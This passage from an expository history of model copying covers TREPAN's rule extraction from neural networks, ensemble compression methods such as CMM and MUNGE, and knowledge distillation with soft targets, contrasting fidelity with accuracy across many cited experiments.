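Other researchers had built the exchange-rate and elevator networks with no plan to extract rules from them. Craven believed these were the first applications of a rule-extraction method to independently developed networks.

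Weigend and colleagues had trained the exchange-rate network on daily data from 1985 onwards. It started with 69 features, including interest rates and stock indices, but training removed the connections to all but 20. The last 216 trading days, ending in January 1994, formed the test set.

The resulting tree had five tests and 14 conditions. On about 80% of the test days, it agreed with the network on whether the dollar-mark rate would rise or fall, and nearly all of that agreement came from the first test. Despite disagreeing on the remaining days, the two were almost equally accurate. The tree was right about the direction on 60.6% of the 216 days and the network on 61.6%, a difference of two days. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* (1997), a journal article on the same case, describes the tree as equal to the network in predictive accuracy.

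C4.5 was right on 52.8% of days and ID2-of-3+ on 59.3%. To check whether TREPAN's advantage came only from the network's choice of features, Craven reran both learners on the 20 features the network had kept. They scored 54.6% and 57.4%, still below TREPAN. The test set was too small for any of the differences in accuracy to be significant at the 5% level.

He then simulated a trader who followed each model's prediction every day and paid a small charge for changing direction. The tree's running profit stayed close to the network's. The best of the other trees finished about ten percentage points lower.

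Craven's explanation was that most of the network's forecasts were close to zero. Forecasts of a tiny rise and a tiny fall are almost the same, but they count as a complete disagreement once they are reduced to "up" and "down". He thought the tree had captured the large forecasts and missed many of the small ones. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since the two models disagreed on about 43 days and each must have been right on roughly half of them. But the experiment covered only one network over one period, and the similar profits are only indirect evidence of where the tree failed to match the network.

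The elevator network gave more direct evidence. Crites and Barto had trained it in a simulation of a ten-storey building with four elevators, where it outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. Whenever a car could either stop or continue, the network estimated the long-term value of each action, based on passengers' waiting times, and selected the better one.

To build the tree, Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions during 30 simulated hours of downward traffic. The tree had four tests and 14 conditions. One of the conditions in its first test is easy to follow: if the car is going up towards any floor from the second to the seventh, it should continue. Craven tested the tree on three new runs of the simulation:

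| Traffic in the test run | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Downward only | 89.4% |
| Downward and upward | 90.8% |
| Downward, with twice as much upward traffic | 91.9% |

Fidelity held up under kinds of traffic that were not used to build the tree. When Craven plotted the network's estimates for a sample of decisions, the cases where the tree and the network disagreed lay close to the line where the estimated values of stopping and continuing were equal. Where the network clearly preferred one action, the tree nearly always chose it too. He suggested adding a third answer, "either", for cases where the network had no strong preference.

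The elevator tests used situations that arose while the network was in control. A tree running the elevators would sometimes make different choices and so face different situations. A building manager therefore couldn't use the tree's agreement of about 90% with the network to predict how long passengers would wait if the tree took over, and Craven did not report a trial with the tree in control.

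According to Craven, one of TREPAN's main limitations was having to reduce numerical outputs to classes. He proposed extending the program to regression trees, whose leaves contain numerical functions instead of classes, so that a copy could show a forecast's size as well as its direction.

### How much work a given fidelity takes

Craven could put a limit on the work needed to add one test to a tree. It grows no faster than

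m² n³ v²

where m is the number of cases in the sample, n is the number of features, and v is the largest number of values that any discrete feature can take. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the limit by eight. This is manageable compared with a search through 3ⁿ candidate rules. But the formula says nothing about how many tests a tree needs to reach a fidelity of, say, 95%.

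Craven looked for an answer in the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. In this framework, an algorithm must produce a model whose error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a time that doesn't grow too fast as ε and δ shrink. Since a copy's error is one minus its fidelity, such a result would bound the time needed to reach any desired fidelity.

The results available in 1996 did not quite apply to extracting a tree from a neural network. Bshouty had shown in 1993 that an algorithm using membership queries can efficiently learn any decision tree over yes-or-no features, but the algorithm returns a logical circuit instead of a tree, and its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the target exactly. For a neural network, that tree could be enormous, even if a small one would match the network on nearly every case.

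The T2 algorithm, published by Auer, Holte and Maass in 1995, came closer to what Craven wanted. It finds a tree with two levels of tests that is nearly as good as the best such tree. This suits someone who has already decided how large a tree they will read. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of levels, and the guarantee requires enough inputs from the real distribution, a distribution TREPAN can only estimate. Craven left open which assumptions, if any, would give TREPAN a guarantee.

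### Five lessons for later copies

These experiments suggest five lessons against which later methods can be judged:

1. Measure fidelity separately from accuracy, on held-out cases from the real distribution. The exchange-rate tree was almost exactly as accurate as the network and still disagreed with it on a fifth of the days.
2. Fidelity depends on where the queries come from. A poor generator can be worse than having no generated queries at all.
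3. More fidelity usually requires a larger copy, and sometimes even a larger copy doesn't help.
4. A single percentage hides where the copy fails and how much those failures matter.
5. Nobody knew how much work it would take to reach a given fidelity.

None of the five concerns whether people could understand the trees, because Craven never asked anyone to read them. He used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility, citing psychological research that people prefer simple concepts. Craven and Shavlik later called the number of conditions a good indicator of comprehensibility. One of the protein-coding trees in the thesis has only two tests, so it is tiny by the first of Craven's measures. The first test is whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second is whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter stretch of DNA. A biologist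 could apply these tests by counting, but might still not know what the network had learned about genes.

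## Copying ensembles: from readable rules to model compression, 1996 to 2006

An ensemble is a group of models that make a prediction together, such as the twenty networks in each of Craven's telephone-fault ensembles. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced a simple way to build one. Bagging makes many versions of the training set by drawing cases at random and putting each one back before the next draw. If the training set is large, each version leaves out about 37% of the cases and contains some of the others more than once. The same learning algorithm trains one model on each version. For a new case, the ensemble predicts the class that gets the most votes from the models, or the average of their answers if the prediction is a number.

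An ensemble of decision trees is often more accurate than a single tree but harder to read. With 50 trees, each patient's record follows 50 paths, and the diagnosis is the one most trees predict. A cardiologist could check every path and still have no short explanation of the vote. The hospital also has to store and run 50 models instead of one. Researchers copied ensembles into single models to solve both problems. In the late 1990s they mostly wanted a model that people could read, but by 2006 the best-known work focused on reducing storage and computation.

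### Back to one tree or one rule set

Breiman and Shang proposed "born again trees" in 1996. A born again tree is a single decision tree that reproduces the behaviour of an ensemble, so that a reader again has one set of paths to follow. Craven applied TREPAN to ensembles of networks with the same aim.

Domingos introduced a similar method, CMM, in 1997 and described it more fully in a journal article the next year. Domingos (1998) used bagging with C4.5RULES, a program that learns if-then rules, to build an ensemble of rule sets. CMM then used the ensemble to generate and classify many new examples, added the original training examples, and ran C4.5RULES on the whole collection to produce a single rule set.

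The new examples matter because an ensemble's boundary between two classes comes from the vote, and no single member contains it. C4.5RULES can find that boundary only if it has enough classified examples on each side.

Domingos tested CMM on 26 data sets and measured how much of bagging's improvement the final rule set kept:

share of the gain kept = (copy's accuracy − single model's accuracy) / (ensemble's accuracy − single model's accuracy)

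If one run of C4.5RULES is right on 80% of cases, the ensemble on 85% and the copy on 83%, the copy keeps 60% of the gain. That was also CMM's average over the 26 data sets. The same calculation works for TREPAN, with Craven's networks as the original and C4.5's trees as the single model. TREPAN kept between 43% of the gain, on promoters, and 87%, on heart disease, with an average of 62% over the six tasks. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, since Craven chose tasks on which networks did well, but both readable copies lost roughly two-fifths of the gain on average.

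CMM's rule sets were also typically two to six times as complex as those from a single run of C4.5RULES. Users could trade accuracy against complexity by changing the number of artificial examples, much as TREPAN's users could by stopping the tree's growth earlier or later.

Domingos wanted the output of a learning program to be accurate, comprehensible and stable, meaning that it changes little when the training data change slightly. He did not list agreement with the ensemble as a goal. He used the ensemble to get better rules, so a rule set that corrected some of the ensemble's mistakes would have been welcome.

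### One network in place of many

In *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, Zeng and Martinez (2000) trained a single neural network to copy an ensemble. They wanted to reduce the large amount of storage and computation that ensembles need, not to produce a readable model. On a large number of real-world data sets, the network needed far less of both and was about as accurate as the ensemble.

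They made two choices that later work took up. One was to train the network on the ensemble's probability for every class, whereas Domingos, like Craven and Shavlik, used only the winning class. If ten models split six to four between "disease" and "okay", the winning class is the same as in a unanimous vote, but the probabilities are quite different. Zeng and Martinez found that the probabilities led to a more accurate copy. (They are an early form of soft targets.)

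The other choice was to generate new inputs from the statistical distribution of the training set. Menke and Martinez (2003), in *Simplifying OCR Neural Networks with Oracle Learning*, doubted that this would work well on complex problems, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. They also tried adding small random errors to the training cases, but early results were not promising. They preferred real, unlabelled cases, as Craven had suggested for TREPAN. For tasks such as reading printed or handwritten characters, unlabelled examples are plentiful, and the large model can label as many as the small one needs.

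Their teacher was a single large network, usually with about 2,000 hidden units, and their students had between 32 and 512. They had 400,000 characters for training. In some experiments the teacher learned from the correct labels of only a fraction of these, then labelled all 400,000 for the student. For comparison, they trained networks of the student's size directly on the correctly labelled fraction:

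| Share of characters with correct labels | Average reduction in error from copying the teacher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17.75% |
| 12.5% | 14.00% |
| 25% | 10.87% |
| 100% | 2.45% |

These reductions are relative, so a small network that misread 10% of characters after ordinary training would misread about 8.2% with the reduction in the top row. The bottom row is the most informative because the student and the ordinary network trained on the same characters. The student still did slightly better, but most of the benefit in the other rows probably came from training on more characters.

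Menke (2002), in *Artificial Neural Network Simplification Through Oracle Learning*, also tested the method on recordings of spoken digits. Students with 20, 50 or 100 hidden units copied teachers that mostly had 800, and made 15.16% fewer errors on average than ordinarily trained networks of the same size. But when 1,000 recordings had labels, the 100-unit students made slightly more errors than ordinarily trained networks of that size.

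Menke reported "oracle similarity", which is the student's accuracy divided by the teacher's. Despite its name, it does not measure fidelity, or how often the student gives the teacher's answer. A student exactly as accurate as its teacher scores 1 even if the two misread different characters. The students reading characters averaged 0.9895, so they kept almost all of the teacher's accuracy.

### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

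By 2004, some researchers were judging copies by fidelity, some by accuracy and some by both. Most of the field used the four criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had listed for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if a new set, extracted after retraining, gives the same classifications. Zhou objected to the list after finding that an algorithm he and two colleagues had developed for network ensembles could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings. The four criteria gave no reason to prefer either.

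Zhou distinguished two goals and dropped a different measure for each. The goal of rule extraction "for" networks is to understand a particular network, so Zhou dropped accuracy. Fidelity was dropped for rule extraction "using" networks, where the goal is to get good rules. Zhou considered the "using" case the main one, since people put up with an unreadable network only because it is more accurate than the alternatives.

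Suppose a network diagnoses ten patients and is wrong about patients 9 and 10. Four sets of rules copy it:

| Rule set | Patients on whom it disagrees with the network | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 100% | 80% |
| B | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| C | 9 and 10 | 80% | 100% |
| D | 1 | 90% | 70% |

A hospital that wants to audit the network should choose A, because C would hide both of the network's mistakes. If it wants rules for diagnosing patients, it should choose C. Each step from A to C gains accuracy and loses fidelity, as Zhou argued.

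Rule set D has lower fidelity and lower accuracy than A. The network was right about patient 1, so correcting the rules there would raise both. Fidelity and accuracy therefore conflict only in the cases that the network gets wrong. In Craven's heart-disease experiment, the network was right on about eight of the 12 patients on whom it and the tree disagreed, so most of the possible improvements to that tree would have raised both measures.

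With three or more classes, a copy can also disagree with the network's wrong answer and still be wrong. If the correct answer is "flu", the network predicts "cold" and the rules give "allergy", the rules lose fidelity without gaining accuracy. Zhou's argument holds only when the copy replaces the network's mistake with the right answer.

The distinction is also hard to act on while training a copy. A generated input, such as an imaginary patient, usually has no known correct class. The teacher's answer is then the only label available, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has to train the copy to agree with the teacher on that input. With *NeC4.5*, Zhou and Jiang (2004) aimed for an accurate and readable decision tree, which is extraction "using" networks. Their method still replaced the correct classes of the training examples with the answers of a network ensemble, then added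 extra examples that the ensemble had helped to generate.

The difference between the two goals appears mainly in testing. Zhou would leave fidelity out when the goal is accuracy, but measuring it can still help find the source of errors. TREPAN's trees for telephone faults were right only 63.3% of the time, but the ensembles they copied were right only 65.3% of the time, so a more faithful copy could hardly have fixed the low accuracy.

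### The teacher and the student in model compression

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil's *Model Compression* (2006) described extraction "using" a model in Zhou's sense, but the copy no longer had to be readable. The most accurate models of the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers. These were too slow for search engines, which process huge numbers of cases, too large for handheld computers and too computationally demanding for hearing aids. The three researchers wanted a small, fast model that performed as well as the ensemble.

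Their teachers came from ensemble selection, a method Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had presented two years earlier in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*. It starts with a library of thousands of models trained with different algorithms and settings. It then builds the ensemble one model at a time, always adding the one that most improves the ensemble's performance. A model that is weaker on its own may improve the ensemble more than a stronger one if it makes different mistakes from the models already chosen.

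Caruana (2007), in a lecture that shares the paper's title, *Model Compression*, described ensembles that used ten learning methods. Such an ensemble might contain decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which share no internal structure. By far the easiest way to copy it is through its inputs and outputs, which is also how TREPAN could be used on almost any classifier.

The student was a single neural network. The ensemble labelled a large set of unlabelled inputs, now usually called the transfer set, and the network trained on those labels. The original training cases alone would often be too few, because a flexible network can match the ensemble on a few thousand cases and still behave quite differently on inputs between them.

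Real unlabelled cases can fill the transfer set where they are plentiful, as in Menke and Martinez's character data. They are scarce in many other applications, so Bucila and colleagues compared three ways of making artificial cases.

### Three ways to invent a case

The simplest way to make artificial cases is to draw each feature separately from its own distribution, but this loses the dependencies between features, as it did in TREPAN. Suppose two features are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1 in real cases. If a program draws them independently, they will differ by more than 0.1 in 81% of the cases it makes.

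The next method estimates the joint distribution of the features with a naive Bayes model. The model divides the cases into clusters and treats the features as independent within each cluster:

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) Π_j p(x_j | c)

Here p(c) is the share of cases in cluster c, and p(x_j | c) is the distribution of feature j within it. To make a case, the program picks a cluster at random and then draws each feature from that cluster's distributions. Ten clusters would largely solve the problem with the two features above. If each covered one tenth of the range, both values would fall in the same tenth and differ by at most 0.1.

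Some dependencies need far more clusters, such as the ten pairs of matching yes-or-no features from the discussion of TREPAN. If the pairs vary independently, an exact model needs a cluster for each of the 1,024 combinations, because a cluster that allowed any pair to vary would also allow that pair's two features to differ.

The third method, MUNGE, doesn't estimate a distribution at all. It makes new cases by mixing the features of real cases that are already similar. (The name is slang for altering data in a way that is hard to describe briefly.) The user chooses the number of passes K, a swap probability p and a local variance parameter s. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*, a master's thesis that adapted the method, sets out the procedure:

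1. Find the nearest neighbour of every training case. The distance between two cases is the ordinary straight-line distance for numerical features, and depends on the number of mismatches for categorical ones.
2. Make a fresh copy of the training cases, without their classes.
3. Go through the copy case by case and feature by feature. With probability p, exchange that feature's value with the neighbour's.
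4. If the feature is categorical, the exchange is a plain swap. If it is numerical, draw the case's new value from a normal distribution centred on the neighbour's old value, and draw the neighbour's new value from one centred on the case's old value.
5. Add all the altered cases to the transfer set, return to step 2 and repeat until there have been K passes.

The normal distributions in step 4 have a standard deviation that depends on how far apart the two values are. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post that implements the method in code, gives it as

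standard deviation = |a − b| / s

where a and b are the two old values. A large s makes the exchange close to a plain swap, and a small s scatters the new values more widely.

In the earlier example, two features never differ by more than 0.1. One training case has the values (0.20, 0.22), and its nearest neighbour has (0.24, 0.25). Here p is 0.5, s is 2, and chance selects only the first feature for an exchange. Its two values are 0.04 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The program draws the case's new value from around 0.24 and gets 0.25, then draws the neighbour's from around 0.20 and gets 0.19. The two cases are now (0.25, 0.22) and (0.19, 0.25). Neither was in the training data, but the two features are still within 0.1 of each other in both. Drawing the features independently could easily have produced (0.20, 0.91).

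The ensemble then labels both new cases, regardless of the correct classes of the two originals, which MUNGE also ignores when it looks for neighbours. SMOTE, a method for enlarging the rarer class in a data set, combines only neighbours of the same class. Because MUNGE can combine neighbours of different classes, some of its new cases may fall close to the boundary the student has to learn.

Each pass produces as many new cases as there are training cases, so 100 passes over Craven's 303 heart patients would produce 30,300. A case that is the nearest neighbour of several others may change several times in one pass. Bodensteiner points out that starting each pass from the original data stops the cases from drifting further away.

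MUNGE preserves the structure of the data because it changes only the features on which neighbouring cases differ. If two neighbours have the same value for a feature, the standard deviation is zero and the value doesn't change. Ordinary random noise, which had given Menke and Martinez disappointing results, alters every feature whether or not similar cases vary in that way.

With the ten matching pairs, if a case differs from its neighbour in only one pair, MUNGE cannot change the other nine. With p at 0.5, the remaining pair still matches half the time, when MUNGE exchanges both of its features or neither. Half the new cases are still impossible, but each has only one wrong pair, whereas independent draws would get five pairs wrong on average.

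MUNGE depends on each case having a close neighbour. With few training cases and many features, the nearest neighbour of an unusual patient may be a very different patient, and mixing the two could produce a patient whose combination of features makes no medical sense. MUNGE also makes few cases far from the training data, so the student has little to learn from there, and its predictions may differ from the ensemble's.

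### The results, and another test of the query distribution

Bucila and colleagues compared the three methods on eight two-class tasks. Students trained on MUNGE's cases performed better than those trained on cases from the other methods. With MUNGE, compression usually caused no significant loss in performance. The student networks had about a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles, so they needed far less memory and computation.

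Readable copies such as CMM's rule sets had kept only about 60% of an ensemble's advantage. The tasks and the generated inputs may explain part of the difference, but the kind of copy must matter too. A rule set has to stay short enough to read, and its simple conditions fit some boundaries badly. A neural student can be as large as the device allows and can represent curved or diagonal boundaries directly.

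TREPAN's default sampling is close to drawing each feature independently, which is in principle the weakest of the three methods. The weakness that Craven had seen on the telephone task therefore appeared again in the 2006 comparison, with a different kind of copy and on different tasks. Because the students all copied the same ensembles, the differences between the samplers can be attributed to the inputs.

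Craven could leave out the generated cases and still build a small tree from the real ones, but Bucila and colleagues needed far more cases than they had, so they looked for a better way to generate them. Both found that realistic inputs made better copies, although Craven judged the copies by their agreement with the original and Bucila and colleagues by their performance on the task.

Task performance was the right measure for their purpose, but it doesn't show how often the student agrees with the ensemble. In a task with two classes, an ensemble might misclassify 10 of 100 cases and its student 11. If the student repeats all ten mistakes and adds one, the two agree on 99 cases, but if they make entirely different mistakes, they agree on only 79. A hospital that replaced the ensemble with the student would see almost the same error rate either way, but with entirely different mistakes,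 21 patients in 100 would get a different diagnosis.

Bodensteiner raised this objection to judging a copy by average performance alone. The thesis therefore compared the teachers' and students' predictions case by case, on 19 data sets ranging from fewer than 1,000 cases to more than 45,000. The teachers included support vector machines and random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees.

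Model compression also did not make the ensemble easier to understand, nor was it meant to. A network with a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters may still have thousands of weights. A doctor who wanted to understand this smaller network, the student, would need to copy it again with a method like TREPAN. The resulting tree would describe the student, including any diagnoses on which it differs from the ensemble.

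## Knowledge distillation: training a small network on a large one's probabilities

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil had copied ensembles into small networks to save memory and computing time. Caruana then used the same procedure to study what simple networks can learn. By the early 2010s, the most accurate networks for speech and images were deep, meaning they had several hidden layers. Shallow networks, with only one, usually did worse. Yet Cybenko had proved in 1989 that a single hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary if it has enough units. Either shallow networks needed an impractical number of units, or ordinary training failed to find good weights for them. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Ba and Caruana investigated this by training shallow networks to copy deep ones.

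### Copying a network's raw scores

The last layer of a network calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Ba and Caruana trained the student on the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities, by minimising the average squared difference between the two networks' logits:

loss = (1/M) Σₓ Σᵢ (zᵢ(x) − vᵢ(x))²

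Here M is the number of cases in the transfer set, zᵢ(x) is the student's logit for class i on case x, and vᵢ(x) is the teacher's.

The softmax hides much of the information in the logits. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A student trained on these probabilities can almost ignore the first two classes, although the teacher's logit for the second is well above its logit for the first. When the student is trained on the logits instead, an error of 5 adds the same amount to the loss for any class.

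The main test used TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences in which the networks had to identify the speech sounds. The teacher was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks. (A convolutional layer looks for the same small patterns at every position in its input.)

| Network | Learned from | Parameters | Sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | Original labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
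| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | Original labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Deep, three hidden layers | Original labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks | Original labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | Ensemble's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | Ensemble's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |

Making the shallow network 15 times larger did not help when it was trained on the original labels. When trained on the ensemble's logits, the smaller shallow network did slightly better than a deep network of the same size. Its number of parameters had not changed, so it must already have been capable of this better solution, and training on the original labels had failed to find it. Still, the smaller shallow network kept only about a third of the ensemble's advantage, and the larger one kept about 70%.

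Ba and Caruana suggested several reasons why the shallow networks learned less from the original labels than from the teacher's scores. Some labels are wrong, and the teacher may correct them. A label may also depend on information missing from the input, whereas the teacher's scores depend only on the input. Unlike a single correct label, the scores also show which sounds the teacher has difficulty telling apart. Finally, shallow networks tend to overfit, or learn accidental details of the training cases, and the teacher's smoother answers seemed to prevent this. A better way to prevent overfitting might therefore have closed part of the gap without a teacher.

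### Shallow students and images

The result was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Ba and Caruana's shallow student needed a convolutional layer and about 30 times as many parameters as one of the deep networks, and it was still less accurate. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues (2016) used a better teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks that classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. For the transfer set, they cropped, mirrored and recoloured the training images and recorded the ensemble's logits for each new version.

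A student might fail only because someone chose its settings badly. To make this less likely, they ran an automated search over settings such as the learning rate and the width of each layer. These are the accuracies of the best students of two sizes:

| Student | 1 million parameters | 31.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No convolution, one hidden layer | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| No convolution, two hidden layers | 66.2% | 74.3% |
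| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

A student with two convolutional layers and a million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million. Adding a fourth or fifth hidden layer didn't help students without convolution. Every type of convolutional student that the group trained both ways did better copying the ensemble than learning from the original labels, but copying could not make up for a missing layer. At 10 million parameters, the gain from copying was 2.7 percentage points with one convolutional layer and about 0.8 with four.

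These accuracies also limit fidelity. A student that classifies 70.2% of images correctly can agree with a teacher that classifies 93.8% correctly on at most 76.4% of them. The student's lack of convolution limited how closely it could match the teacher, just as the tree form limited Craven's copies on the promoter data.

### Softening the probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the procedure the name "distillation" and found a way to use probabilities without losing the information in the small ones. They added a number T, called the temperature, to the softmax:

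qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the logits and so moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose the logits for three classes are 6, 3 and 0:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.384 | 0.331 | 0.285 |

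Raising the temperature T never changes the order of the classes. At T = 1, the second and third classes together receive only 5% of the probability, so a student can do well while ignoring the difference between them. At T = 3, they receive a third of the probability.

In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network may be almost certain that a handwritten digit is a 2, and give it one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, these chances may be reversed. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at T = 1 such tiny probabilities have almost no effect on training.

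The teacher produces its soft targets at a raised temperature, and the student uses the same temperature while it learns to match them. Once training is over, the student goes back to T = 1. If the correct classes are known, the student can learn from them at the same time. The combined loss is

loss = w T² C_soft + (1 − w) C_hard

C_soft = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, with both networks at temperature T

C_hard = −log(the student's probability for the correct class, at T = 1)

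In these formulas, pᵢ is the teacher's probability for class i, qᵢ is the student's, and w sets the weight of the soft targets. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the correct classes much less weight than the soft targets. A small student can rarely match its teacher exactly, and they found that it helped if the student's errors were in the direction of the correct answer.

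The factor T² keeps the two parts of the loss in balance. Training changes each logit in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that logit. The gradient of C_soft shrinks roughly as 1/T², so at T = 20 the soft targets would lose most of their influence if their part of the loss were not multiplied by T² = 400.

### Why high temperatures lead back to logits

The same calculation shows how distillation is related to Ba and Caruana's method. For one case, the gradient of C_soft with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is

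∂C_soft/∂zᵢ = (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

When T is much larger than the logits, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. With N classes, and vᵢ for the teacher's logits, this gives

∂C_soft/∂zᵢ ≈ (1/T) [ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T) − (1 + vᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ vⱼ/T) ]

Now suppose that each network's logits average zero on every case. The sums disappear, which leaves

∂C_soft/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the logits. At very high temperatures, distillation therefore amounts to matching logits.

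The teacher's logits of 6, 3 and 0 become 3, 0 and −3 when they average zero, and its probabilities stay the same. Suppose the student's logits are 1, 0 and −1. It has the second logit right, and the other two are off by −2 and 2. The table shows the gradient multiplied by N T², so that the rows are comparable:

| Temperature | First logit | Second logit | Third logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.86 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
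| 3 | −1.95 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| 20 | −2.06 | 0.13 | 1.92 |
| High-temperature limit | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Training raises a logit when its gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. At T = 1, training lowers the second logit, which is already right, more than the third, which is too high. At T = 20, it corrects the first and third by nearly equal amounts and barely changes the second.

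A higher temperature isn't always better. The teacher's training barely constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, and a small student has little capacity to spare for copying it. When Hinton and colleagues gave their student 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

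### Handwritten digits, a missing 3 and speech

Their first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. To reduce overfitting, the program switched off units at random during the teacher's training and shifted the images by up to two pixels. The smaller network had 800 units per layer and was trained without either measure.

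| Network | Errors on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 67 |
| Smaller network, correct labels only | 146 |
| Smaller network, with soft targets at T = 20 | 74 |

The student kept about 91% of the teacher's advantage. It was trained without shifted images, but the soft targets seem to have passed on some of what the teacher had learned from them.

In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors on the test images, including 133 on the 1,010 images of a 3. Most of the errors occurred because the student had learned to treat 3s as very rare, so its bias for that class, the constant added to the class's logit, was much too low. After the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors in total, including only 14 on the 3s. It therefore classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly, even though it had been trained without any.

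The soft targets for the other digits make this possible. If the teacher gives one 8 a higher probability of being a 3 than another 8, the student learns something about the shape of a 3 from both. A student that learned only the winning class, as TREPAN does, would learn almost nothing about 3s from such a transfer set. But the researchers chose the correction of 3.5 because it worked best on the test images, so someone with no 3s to test on would have to set it another way.

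When the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, the student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction to the biases. The choice of inputs still affected the student, although soft targets made it much less dependent on that choice than Craven's trees were.

The speech experiment used a slightly outdated version of the network behind voice search on Android phones. It had about 85 million parameters and was trained on about 2,000 hours of spoken English. For each short slice of sound, called a frame, it chose among 14,000 labels, and another program assembled the results into words.

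| System | Frames correct | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten such networks | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Single student of the ensemble | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept about 86% of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy. It was the same size as each member of the ensemble, so it needed only a tenth of the ensemble's computation, but this result doesn't show that a smaller network would have done as well.

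### What had changed since TREPAN

Craven wanted a tree that people could read, and he counted a disagreement with the network as a failure. In distillation, the student model doesn't have to be readable, although some researchers later used soft targets to train readable "soft decision trees". The student is judged mainly on its accuracy. Hinton and colleagues reported their students' errors, but not how often the students agreed with their teachers.

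Hinton and colleagues also found that the teacher's own training set worked well as the transfer set, so they needed no generator like TREPAN's or MUNGE. But soft targets require more access to the teacher than TREPAN does, because the teacher has to return probabilities or logits instead of only a class.

Distillation made up for one weakness of TREPAN, whose elevator tree disagreed with the network mainly where the network rated two actions almost equally. Soft targets record how close the two ratings were, so a student that gives the other action a slightly higher probability makes only a small error.

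### How often students agree with their teachers

Many accounts of distillation assumed that an accurate student had acquired its teacher's knowledge. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) compared the two networks' answers. They measured fidelity on test cases and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the networks' probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. In the main experiments, the students learned only from their teachers, without the correct labels.

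Accurate models often agree without copying, which made some of Craven's fidelity figures hard to interpret. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained another student in the same way, but from an independent teacher. If this student agreed with the first teacher as often as that teacher's own student did, the agreement would be weak evidence of copying.

High fidelity was possible on an easy task. The group trained a small network on 200 MNIST digits, then trained a second network with the same architecture on the first one's answers to a much larger set of images. With enough images, the two networks agreed on more than 99% of test cases.

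The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56s, convolutional networks with 56 layers. Their agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the transfer set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement. In many cases, students of independent teachers agreed with the ensemble nearly as often as its own students did.

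The pattern was similar for film reviews from the website IMDB, which the networks classified as positive or negative, and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs:

| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

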